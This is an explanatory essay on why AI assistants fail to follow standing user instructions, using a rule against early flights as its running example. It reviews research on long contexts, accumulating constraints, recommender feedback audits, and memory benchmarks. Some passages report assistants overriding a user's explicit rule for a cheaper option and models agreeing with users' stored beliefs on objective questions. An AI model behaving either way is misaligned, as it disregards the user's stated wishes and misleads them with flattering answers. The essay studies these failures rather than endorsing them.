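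Du and colleagues had the model first copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only that copy and the question. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most about 4 points on a different benchmark. The method depends on the model copying the right text. If the model treated the flight rule as irrelevant to Denver and left it out, it could not notice the mistake when working from the new prompt.

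### Other instructions

A user who gives one standing instruction will probably give more. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens as instructions accumulate and a conversation continues. The researchers collected 1,446 constraints from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and left out those that models usually satisfy without being told. They then simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which a user with an invented background asks everyday questions. A turn counts as correct only if the answer satisfies every constraint in force.

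Ten of the 11 models had open weights, and the other, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did best. The table gives the drop in accuracy between the first turn and the fiftieth.

| How the user gives the constraints | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start and two more later, one at a time | 63% | 40% |
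| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The 63% looks worse than it is, partly because those conversations begin with one constraint and end with three. Accuracy would fall even if the models never got worse at following any single constraint. The judge model adds to the fall because it recognised only 88.3% of the answers that followed a constraint. If its errors were independent, a model that never broke a constraint would score 88% with one constraint and 69% (0.883<sup>3</sup>) with three.

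A fairer comparison holds the number of constraints equal. Once all three constraints were in place, models did worse if they had received them one at a time than if they had received them all at the start. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new ones. Models may also do worse because they imitate their own earlier answers, many of which were written before the third constraint arrived and did not have to satisfy it.

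Instructions dropping out of the context window cannot explain all of the decline. In the conversations with random changes, the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns, yet accuracy fell. When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, but then often fell faster than before. This suggests that the models could still follow instructions late in a conversation and older instructions had lost influence.

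These results all come from single conversations and mostly concern style and format, so they are more relevant to a long June session in which the user keeps adding requirements than to a rule from March that appears in a fresh prompt.

*MultiVerse* (November 2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools, covers other kinds of instruction. On average, the agents most often violated instructions about the content and format of answers, when to ask the user a question, and which procedures to follow. Instructions specific to the software around the model did not change this pattern. In tasks that required information only the user had, agents ended 29.5% of attempts without receiving a reply from the user. A travel assistant with the same tendency would book the 7:15 without asking whether the low fare justified an exception.

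The user in the Denver request also asks for the cheapest way to get there, which competes with the standing instruction. Booking the cheapest flight that leaves after 9 a.m. would satisfy both. But "cheapest" is newer, is part of the current request, and identifies one flight on the list, so a model that gives it too much weight will choose the 7:15.

### What happens inside the model

Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. An attention head, one of many small units that do this in parallel, gives every earlier token a score *s* and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

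*a*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>)

More text can therefore dilute the share of attention any one token receives. Suppose a token in the flight rule scores 3 points higher than every other token, which makes its weight about 20 times theirs. Among 100 other tokens, it receives 20 / 120 = 17% of the attention. Among 10,000, it receives 0.2%. Real attention heads can avoid this dilution by scoring an important token much higher.

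Dilution also cannot explain why accuracy still fell when the filler was blocked from receiving any attention. Du and colleagues connect their results with earlier work that attributed the problem to training, because models may see too few examples of related text so far apart. That explanation fits their results, but they did not test it by changing the training.

Some researchers have looked for attention heads that favour the prompt and heads that favour what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research in which these heads switched roles when the conflict between the two sources changed slightly. Turning off one head is therefore unlikely to make a model follow its notes reliably.

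The evidence about instruction tuning is somewhat stronger. Goyal and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in their models' use of the passage to the mixture of training examples. Questions that can be answered only from the passage produce the largest errors at first, so training pushes the model to read the passage. Once it has learned this, the remaining improvement comes mostly from questions it can also answer from memory, and training pushes it back towards memory. The researchers proved this for a simplified one-layer model, and changing the training examples partly reduced the decline in real models. Attention to the passage rose and fell in the same way, but they do not claim that this caused the change in behaviour.

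*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) also supports this view. Few examples in three common tuning datasets required the model to use information from the user's text, which fits the paper's hypothesis that models learn to give the user's words less weight. The loss of context-awareness appeared when the prompt was formatted as a chat, with markers for the user and the assistant.

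A similar imbalance in training may affect standing instructions. If most training examples reward a good answer to the latest request, and few penalise breaking a rule from months earlier, a model could learn to consider almost nothing but the latest request. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments varied how often training rewarded following an old rule.

### Why a flight rule differs from a retrieved document

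A retrieved document usually supplies a fact that answers the question. The flight rule instead limits which answers to "What is the cheapest way to reach Denver?" are acceptable. The model may detect that it lacks an answer when the document is missing, but without the rule, the list of fares still answers the question completely and nothing in it looks wrong.

By the definition in *Sufficient Context*, the list of fares is enough to answer the question without the flight rule, even though the rule changes which flight the assistant should book.

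The rule also doesn't contradict anything the model believes. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between a prompt and a model's knowledge have little effect on tasks that need little knowledge, and comparing 7:15 with 9:00 needs almost none. The model's beliefs about facts are therefore an unlikely reason for the booking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a contradicting sentence in 99% of cases, but this is weak evidence about whether it would follow the flight rule, both because the rule contradicts no belief and because the sentence directly answered the question.

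Techniques for ignoring irrelevant documents might even make an assistant worse at following standing instructions. *CUB* counts a model as successful with an irrelevant passage if the passage does not change its answer. Training that rewards this could teach a model to disregard any text that does not help answer the question, and a note about 9 a.m. seems unhelpful until the assistant compares departure times.

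Some direct evidence indicates that using documents and following instructions are separate abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), researchers trained Vicuna-7B, an early open model, on tasks that required it to rely on a supplied text. Its answers became more faithful to the text, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. Its answers also became much shorter, which could have lowered those scores, but the scores still fell considerably when the researchers compared only answers of similar length.

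## Fourth view: the system treats the instruction as one signal among many

The fourth view blames the system's design. On this view, the system takes "Never book me a flight that leaves before 9 a.m." as evidence that the user dislikes early flights, weighs it against everything else it knows, and picks whatever comes out best. In the third view, by contrast, the model reads the instruction as a rule, but a habit, another note or the word "cheapest" influences its answer more. OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording allows for the fourth view, since both say the assistant should "consider" a user's instructions.

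Recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a feed of videos or posts, have worked this way for years. They let people give explicit negative feedback, for example by pressing "dislike" or "not interested". People who press these buttons often expect the feed to stop showing that kind of thing, and several audits have measured how far it does.

### How a feed weighs a dislike

Most recommenders work in three stages, as DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, explain. The system collects a pool of possible posts, ranks them, and then adjusts the order, for example to stop one author from filling the feed. To rank a post, it typically predicts how likely this user is to react in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

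score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + …

Each *p* is the probability of one reaction and each *w* is that reaction's weight, which is positive for reactions the platform wants and negative for reactions such as a dislike.

Suppose a user has disliked a cooking video and the system is considering another. In this invented example, the user's likely watching adds 0.30 to the score, likely liking adds 0.10, and the dislike subtracts 0.12:

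0.30 + 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.28

The best rival scores 0.25, so the cooking video still comes first. The dislike lowered the video's score, but only a penalty of more than 0.15 would have changed the result. If the rival had scored 0.30, the same dislike would have moved the rival into first place. The button seems to the user to work on some days and fail on others, although the penalty is always the same.

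A block list is a filter. The system removes every blocked item, so it makes no difference how high the item would have scored.

The social network X uses both methods. In August 2026 it published the code that ranks its main feed, including the weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them, and these are some of the main ones:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
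|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

X's code multiplies each weight, such as 0.5 for a like and 234 for a report, by the chance that this particular viewer will react that way, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. X's developers added this explanation to the code after some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the report subtracts 234 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.012, about half as much.

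Pressing "not interested" presumably leads the model to predict a higher chance that the user will press the button again on similar posts. For the same reason, the formula subtracts 43.2 times that chance rather than a flat 43.2, so a predicted chance of 1% would subtract 0.43. If the penalties on a post outweigh everything in its favour, X ranks it below all the posts with better scores, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the same code. Even then, this step only moves the post down the list and does not remove it.

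Before ranking, X removes posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts that contain words the user has muted. If the model only predicts that the user might mute an author, that author's posts lose some points. Antipov's list of filters includes none for "not interested".

X's January 2026 code already gave negative weights to predicted negative reactions, PPC Land reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in an earlier formula, from when X was called Twitter, but thought that "more explicit and intuitive controls" would be far better.

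Suppose a user says never to book a flight before 9 a.m., and the assistant treats an earlier departure as if it added $100 to the fare. It then counts a $180 flight at 7:15 as $280. If a 9:40 flight costs $250, the assistant books the 9:40, but if the 9:40 costs $310, it books the 7:15. The assistant acts as though the user had said "unless it saves me more than $100". A bigger penalty raises that threshold, but only a filter that excludes early flights makes the assistant follow the rule whatever the fares.

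### Mozilla's audit of YouTube

In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested how well YouTube's buttons work. *Does This Button Work?* describes an audit with 22,722 volunteers and a survey that asked 2,757 people how much control they felt they had. Many respondents felt the buttons made no difference.

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes the experiment. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. For each of four groups, the button sent YouTube a different signal: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" and "remove from watch history". For the control group it sent nothing, which showed how often YouTube would recommend similar videos anyway.

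Mozilla paired each rejected video with every video YouTube later recommended to the same person. It counted a recommendation as unwanted if the two videos were too similar. One volunteer, for instance, rejected a list of scary twist endings in horror films and later received a list of scary opening scenes from the same channel. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and Mozilla used their judgements to train a model to estimate similarity for the rest of its data, which covered more than 500 million recommended videos.

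Every YouTube button reduced unwanted recommendations, but none by as much as half. Compared with the control group, users got 11% fewer with "not interested", 12% fewer with "dislike", 29% fewer with removal from watch history and 43% fewer with "don't recommend channel", according to Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*.

Unwanted recommendations made up only about 2.3% of pairs in the control group. If the reductions applied to that rate, about 23 of every 1,000 videos recommended after a rejection would resemble the rejected video when the user gave no feedback, compared with 20 after "not interested" and 13 after "don't recommend channel". This conversion is rough because Mozilla compared the groups using only the pairs its assistants had reviewed, which were not typical of all recommendations.

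Mozilla's interpretation is close to the fourth view. It noted that users might understand "don't recommend channel" and "remove from history" as specific instructions, and "dislike" and "not interested" as expressions of preference. The first two worked better, so Mozilla assumed they send YouTube a stronger signal, but it couldn't check this without access to YouTube's code.

Even the clearest instruction, "don't recommend channel", did not block the channel completely. About 0.1% of later recommendations still came from the same channel as the rejected video, when none should have, compared with about 0.4% in the control group. Some volunteers may have given YouTube a reason to ignore the request, perhaps by finding one of the channel's videos through a search and watching it. Mozilla thought it unlikely that this explained every case.

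Mozilla found no significant change in the buttons' effect over time, whether it looked at the first week, the first four weeks or later. This is mildly encouraging for an instruction that has to last from March to June, because it suggests that a weak signal can at least continue to have an effect.

YouTube objected to the audit. Its spokeswoman, Elena Hernandez, told The Hill (*Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*) that viewers can ask to avoid particular videos and channels, but not whole topics or speakers, and that Mozilla's definition of "similar" did not account for this. She said YouTube does not filter out entire topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. She also pointed out that the volunteers did not represent YouTube's users, and said that the users YouTube surveys are generally satisfied with their recommendations.

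The point about topics is fair, because a second horror list doesn't break any instruction if "not interested" applies only to one video. But then the button covers much less than many users expect, and they have no way to state the wider rule they have in mind. The objection also doesn't explain the channel results, since YouTube agrees that viewers can block a channel. An unrepresentative sample of volunteers makes it harder to generalise the percentages to all users, but random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair.

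### Automated accounts and a much larger effect

A second audit of YouTube from the same year, Liu, Wu and Resnick's *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), suggests the opposite. It used 140 automated accounts, of which 139 ran successfully. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right. The account then tried to remove the topic from its recommendations by repeating one method 40 times. For example, an account using the "not interested" button loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first recommended video from a known channel on the topic, if there was one, and refreshed the page.

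On the homepage, choosing "not interested" reduced recommendations on the topic by an average of 88%. It worked for all four topics. The topic's share of recommendations fell from 42% to 2% for criticism of religion and from 28% to 10% for the political left. Recommendations did not change significantly for accounts that only refreshed the homepage.

The two audits disagree most about "not interested", which was the least effective control with Mozilla's volunteers and the most effective with the automated accounts:

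| Control | Reduction with Mozilla's volunteers | Reduction on the homepage with automated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% on videos already watched, 30% on recommended ones |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |

The results differ partly because the audits counted different things. Liu and colleagues counted every video on a broad topic. After an account used "don't recommend channel", at most 2% of its homepage recommendations were on-topic videos from channels it had rejected, but between 16% and 24% were on-topic videos from other channels. The topic therefore remained even though the button mostly worked as labelled. Mozilla compared each recommendation with one rejected video. Because videos from the same channel are often similar, this method favours a button that blocks channels. This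 can't fully explain the difference, because "don't recommend channel" was also Mozilla's most effective button when the two videos came from different channels.

The automated accounts were also more consistent than the volunteers. They could press the button up to 40 times on a single topic, and did nothing else. A volunteer might reject one horror video and watch another the same evening, sending YouTube the opposite signal. Volunteers could also still use YouTube's own buttons, so some people in the control group may have sent feedback even though their Mozilla button sent none, which would make the measured difference smaller. The volunteers probably had long viewing histories, while each automated account had watched only 40 videos before it started pressing the button.

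The buttons' effect also depends on where the recommendations appear. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any button on the recommendations shown beside a playing video. Mozilla found that the buttons had less effect there than on the homepage. Both findings suggest that the current video strongly influences those recommendations, so earlier feedback matters less. Similarly, a request for the cheapest way to Denver could give an assistant so much information about what the user wants now that an old preference adds little.

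The 88% is a good estimate of what persistent feedback can do on a homepage, although it rests on only 50 recommendations for each topic. Mozilla's lower figures are probably the closer comparison for a standing instruction, because the user states the flight rule once, in March, and then behaves as usual.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 people and adjusted the answers to match adult YouTube users in the United States. About 44% did not know that "not interested" existed. Those who had used the buttons rated "don't recommend channel" at 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness and "not interested" at 3.4. These ratings fit Mozilla's ranking better than the ranking from the automated accounts. Users may also notice a missing channel more easily than a topic that has become rarer.

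### When later behaviour contradicts the button

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, a more recent study of TikTok, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) built automated accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting until such videos filled their feeds. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts, so that several accounts with the same history could behave differently from then on.

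In the first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". That last share is about what an account with no history would receive. It is 84% lower than the share for accounts that kept watching, which is close to the 88% reduction on YouTube. In the full experiment, "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of 15 runs, and about as much in the other five.

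The researchers then had some of the accounts start watching the topic again. Among accounts that had previously skipped the videos, the topic returned in 11 of 15 runs, meaning that they received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. Among accounts that had used "Not Interested", it returned in 5 of 15. The topic therefore returned less often after explicit feedback than after skipping, but new behaviour could still override that feedback.

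Northeastern University (2026), where the researchers work, wrote that unwanted topics may reappear "within minutes after stopping" use of the button. But the accounts had also gone back to watching the videos, so the experiment does not show that the topic would return if a user stopped pressing the button without watching them again.

A system that learns from behaviour has good reason to give an earlier signal less weight when the user acts against it, since people who start watching cooking videos again have often changed their minds. A standing instruction should not lose weight for the same reason. Suppose the user's mother falls ill in May and the user books a 6:30 flight to see her. If the assistant counts this as evidence about the user's tastes, it will give the rule against early flights less weight and be more likely to book the 7:15 to Denver in June. It should instead treat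 the May flight as an exception the user chose to make, and still apply the rule to the Denver trip.

### Training a recommender to respond

How much a dislike affects recommendations also depends on how engineers train the system. In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) studied the part of a recommender that picks a few hundred candidates from a huge collection before another part ranks them. They tested their method on a short-form content platform with billions of users. Engineers usually train such models to predict what people will enjoy. The model may receive a past dislike as input, but this training doesn't teach it what to leave out.

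Wang and colleagues added a second term to the quantity that training tries to make small, known as the loss:

*L* = −Σ<sub>wanted</sub> *r*<sub>i</sub> log(*p*<sub>i</sub>) − Σ<sub>unwanted</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> log(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model recommends item *i* to this user, and *r*<sub>i</sub> and *w*<sub>i</sub> are weights that the engineers choose. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to recommend items that people responded to well (the first sum) and less likely to recommend items that they disliked or skipped (the second sum). With a weight of 1, a disliked item adds 0.69 to the loss if *p* is 0.5 and 0.01 if *p* is 0.01.

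To measure the effect, the researchers simulated users who each went through 50 items. At the last item, they compared two versions of the same user. One watched the item for a long time, and the other watched it just as long but also pressed "dislike". They then checked how much the dislike reduced similar recommendations at the next step.

| How the model used dislikes | Fewer items with similar content | Fewer items by the same creator |
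|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| As information about the user | 22.7% | 22.8% |
| As information, and as examples in training | 60.8% | 64.1% |

Telling the model what a user disliked had some effect, and training it to act on dislikes nearly tripled that effect. More than a third of the similar items still remained.

With real users, the changes were smaller. Using dislikes in both ways reduced the rate of dislikes on the homepage by 2.44%, and repeated dislikes of the same creator by 9.6%. Using them only as information reduced the homepage rate by 0.34%, which could have been chance. The changes were small partly because other parts of the system already responded to dislikes. The dislike rate is also a less direct measure than the simulation, because it depends on everything else in the feed and on how often people bother to press the button.

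*When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models negative feedback in more detail for a video platform. It reports that average watch time rose by 6.2% and that the rate at which users quickly skipped a video fell by 9.4%. Both results are useful to the platform, but neither measures how often it showed people something they had asked not to see.

Another approach is to let users set the weights. MySky, a feed that runs on the social network Bluesky and had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026, has sliders for how much to favour engaging posts, constructive posts and politics, and users can also choose how much of the feed comes from people they follow. DiResta, who helped to build it, and Kramer contrast this with ordinary platforms, where "you can give the machine signals and hope it takes the hint". But sliders only set weights, so they can't express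 a condition such as "no politics before breakfast". Users of an assistant can state any condition they like in words, but they can't see how much weight the assistant gives it.

### How far the comparison applies to assistants

None of these audits or experiments tested an assistant. They show that a system can receive a clear "no more of this", store it, respond to it, and still produce what the user didn't want. The idea that an assistant books the 7:15 for the same reason is an inference.

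There are good reasons to doubt this view. When a user presses "not interested" on a horror video, the recommender has to guess whether the user objects to the video, the channel, the topic or the timing. The flight rule contains the condition, the limit and the word "never", and a language model can read all three. An assistant also has no single ranking score in which the rule counts for, say, −0.12. X can publish its weight for "not interested", but nobody can look up a language model's weight for "before 9 a.m.", and the model may not handle the rule as a fixed penalty.

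Feeds and assistants also do different jobs. A feed shows hundreds of items, so removing 88% of the unwanted ones is a clear improvement, and the user can scroll past the rest. An assistant books one flight, so if it avoided 88% of the early flights it would otherwise have booked, the user would still sometimes end up on one.

The comparison works better for the parts of an assistant that do use categories or scores. For example, if *MAESTRO*'s booking agent has stored the flight rule as a "soft" preference, a low price can outweigh it, much as a prediction that a user will watch something can outweigh the user's dislike of it. If the assistant searches for flights through a travel site that ranks them by price and convenience, the rule may become one factor in that ranking before the language model sees the list. In both cases, the word "never" would be lost before the model chose a flight.

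Training is another possible link. Recommenders learn from reactions to what they have just shown, and developers may train assistants partly on people's ratings of individual answers. Someone who rates the June answer sees a cheap flight that arrives in time for the meeting. Unless they can also see the March instruction, they have no reason to mark the answer down, and the user's annoyance at the airport comes too late to affect the rating. Wang and colleagues' recommender responded much more strongly to dislikes when its training also included examples of what to leave out, instead of only receiving the dislikes as information. A note in an assistant's prompt is like a dislike received only as information, so this result supports the conjecture that assistants need training examples that penalise breaking an old rule. It does so only by analogy, because a recommender has to learn what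 a dislike means, whereas a language model can already read the rule.

The fourth view can be tested by varying the price. If the assistant treats the rule as a penalty, it should follow the rule when a later flight costs $10 more and break it when the later flight costs $300 more. If the rule never reached the prompt, or the assistant did not recognise that it applied, the assistant should choose the 7:15 in both cases. A change in behaviour between the two prices would show that the rule was present and had some influence, but it would not distinguish the fourth view from the third, since a model that reads the rule correctly could also break it for a large saving.

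Replacing the penalty with a filter, such as software that removes early flights from the list, would enforce the rule whatever the fare, but it would also prevent the assistant from making exceptions. If every flight that reaches Denver in time for the meeting leaves before 9 a.m., the filter leaves no usable flights, while a system that weighs the rule against the user's other needs can still find one.

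## Fifth view: stored instructions are also applied where they should not be

Sometimes an assistant should not apply a stored instruction. If a user who has asked for jokes and emojis wants a letter asking a court clerk for more time to file a document, the assistant should leave them out. If the user asks for the cheapest flight to Denver for a colleague, the assistant should not apply the rule against flights before 9 a.m., which covers the user's own trips. The colleague may be happy to leave at 7:15 and save money.

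On the fifth view, an assistant is often right not to apply a stored instruction, and pushing it to obey its memory more would make it apply more instructions where it shouldn't. Three benchmarks published between January and March 2026 measure this mistake. They mostly put the user's notes or preferences in the prompt to imitate memory from earlier sessions, without running those sessions. The strongest models they tested were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

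### Jokes in formal letters

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a preference suits the occasion. They invented 10 users, each with about 152 stored notes, five of which were preferences: a role for the assistant to play, a format, a tone, a marker such as emojis, and a nickname. Models then wrote messages for every user in 39 formal situations, such as applying for a bank loan or resolving a tax discrepancy. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each preference suited each situation, and the benchmark includes only the cases on which all three agreed.

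It has two measures:

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences

A perfect assistant would score 0% on misapplication and 100% on appropriate application.

| Model | Misapplication | Appropriate application |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% |
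| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3% | 87.4% |
| K-EXAONE-236B | 60.3% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.2% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.5% | 49.8% |

In a typical situation, 1.7 of the five preferences were suitable and 3.3 were not. At the rates Gemini 3 Pro applied each kind, a message would reflect about 1.5 suitable preferences and 2.9 unsuitable ones. One model wrote up the details of a legal dispute as a school newsletter that began "Good morning, class!" All ten models could list every preference when asked, so the mistakes were not failures of recall.

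Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that follow preferences more often also misapply them more often. Across the ten models, this pattern depends almost entirely on Mistral-7B, which applied few preferences, whether or not they were suitable. Without it, the correlation between the two rates is close to zero. The first four models in the table applied suitable preferences almost equally often, yet Gemini 3 Pro misapplied more than twice as many as GPT-5.2.

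The conclusion holds better when the same model runs in different ways. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-235B and K-EXAONE raised the rates of both appropriate application and misapplication. Telling models to apply only the preferences that suited the task lowered both rates, but misapplication fell much more. It dropped from 86.5% to 12.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 53% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 41% to 21.5% for GPT-5.2, while appropriate application fell by no more than 4 points for any of them. With this prompt, Qwen3-235B did better on both measures with reasoning than without it.

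With the prompt, GPT-5.2 still applied more than one in five unsuitable preferences. But the prompt prevented far more mistakes than it caused, so a model can learn to avoid applying unsuitable preferences without ignoring its memory in general.

### Notes that affect unrelated answers

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for two other kinds of mistake. In cross-domain leakage, a note about one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. For example, notes about education often appeared in answers to medical questions. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief or self-description makes the model agree with the user when the question needs an objective answer. For instance, if the user asks whether early flights are delayed less often, the assistant should give the same answer whether or not it has the flight rule.

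*PersistBench* has 200 cases of each kind. It also has 100 cases where memory should help, so a model cannot do well by ignoring every note. The table gives failure rates for some of the models and the median for all 18.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failing to use helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
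| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are too high to describe ordinary use. The researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that would make models fail, then tested them on other models. For leakage and sycophancy, they also gave each model three attempts at a case and counted it as failed if any of the three answers was bad. A leakage rate of 53% could therefore mean that as few as 18% of individual answers were bad. Still, the notes seem to be the main cause of leakage, because failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers swapped in notes from other cases.

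In one group of leakage cases, as with the colleague's booking, the user asks about somebody else in a similar situation. Models wrongly applied the user's own details to that person 45% of the time on average.

Attempts to prevent misuse of memory often made models miss useful notes. When the researchers raised the similarity threshold for including a note in the prompt, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97%. Having a language model choose the notes reduced leakage from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful notes only from 19% to 27%, but it left sycophancy almost unchanged.

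The best compromise came from a prompt that an automatic method had improved by trial and error. The prompt instructed models to sort notes into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant ones, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. Developers can therefore reduce one kind of error without an equal rise in the other, but not just by making memory stronger or weaker.

### Judging which preferences apply

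*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people are much better than models at recognising when a preference is irrelevant. Its benchmark, RPEval, pairs everyday requests with stored preferences that may determine the answer, contribute to it, or be irrelevant. For example, if someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep, the assistant should ignore the preference.

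The researchers told four models to judge whether each preference applied, and compared their answers with people's. The table gives the share of correct judgements. In the last column, each request came with several preferences, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right about all of them.

| | Should ignore | Should contribute | Should determine | Several preferences, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
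| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 2% |

Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The results for the three larger models fit that claim, but the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of the four when there was only one preference. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

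The flight rule should determine which flight the assistant books, and GPT-4.1 did nearly as well as people on preferences like this. But this test, like a recall test, points the model to the preference, while a request for a flight does not.

To improve these judgements, the researchers built a method called RP-Reasoner. The model lists several things the user might mean and considers how the user would have phrased each one:

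P(meaning | request, memory) ∝ P(request | meaning, memory) × P(meaning | memory)

The first factor on the right is low if the user would probably have chosen other words to express that meaning. The second is how likely the meaning is, given what the assistant knows about the user. RP-Reasoner ranks the possible meanings on each factor, rather than calculating the probabilities, and picks the one with the best combined rank. In tests with several preferences, it handled every preference correctly in 24% of answers, compared with 6.7% for the best ordinary prompt. It also fixed about 80% of a set of known failures from a commercial assistant.

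### How much memory a user wants

The same user may want an assistant to follow past work closely one day and take a fresh look the next. In *Controllable Memory Usage*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated long research and tutoring projects to see whether models could adjust how much they relied on memory. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (based mostly on general knowledge) to 5 (closely following the project's history). Answers from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly scored 4 or 5, even when the prompt asked the model to rely little on memory.

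The error is the distance between the level the user wanted and the level of the answer, and it averaged 1.40 for GPT-5 and 1.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If users want each of the five levels equally often, an assistant that always answers at level 4 has an average error of (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 1.4. GPT-5 may therefore have done little better than an assistant that ignored what the user wanted. Additional training reduced Qwen3-8B's error from 1.57 to 1.13, only slightly better than the 1.2 it would get by always answering at level 3.

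Here old material outweighed the current request, the reverse of what happened with the 7:15 booking. But a language model simulated the users' wishes, so this is not evidence of how much memory people want.

### Has the user changed their mind?

A user who asks for the cheapest way to reach Denver may have changed their mind about the flight rule, forgotten it, or assumed that the assistant would still apply it. The request could be worded the same way in all three cases.

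One simple policy is to follow the newest instruction, which works when the user says "early flights are fine now". Applied strictly, though, this policy would make standing instructions useless, because every request is newer than the standing instructions that should govern it.

OpenAI addresses such conflicts in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it revised in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people intend and prefer. By that description, a memory is evidence of what the user wants rather than a command.

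According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new guidance tells models to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override details of the request. "Cheapest" is a detail of the June request, so a model might take this guidance as a reason to book the 7:15. But the Spec also tells models to check when they expect that a user might not endorse a request on reflection. An assistant that silently assumes the user has dropped the flight rule is treating a prediction about the user "as a decision the user has already made", which OpenAI warns against in a passage Mowshowitz quotes.

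According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also requires users to be explicit to override some of OpenAI's principles, while context can override weaker defaults, called guidelines. The same distinction would suit users' own instructions. A preference for late starts could give way to a request for the cheapest fare, but a "never" instruction would hold until the user made an exception. OpenAI does not appear to separate these two kinds of instruction in its goals for ChatGPT's memory, where it lists following "preferences and constraints" as a single aim.

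All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

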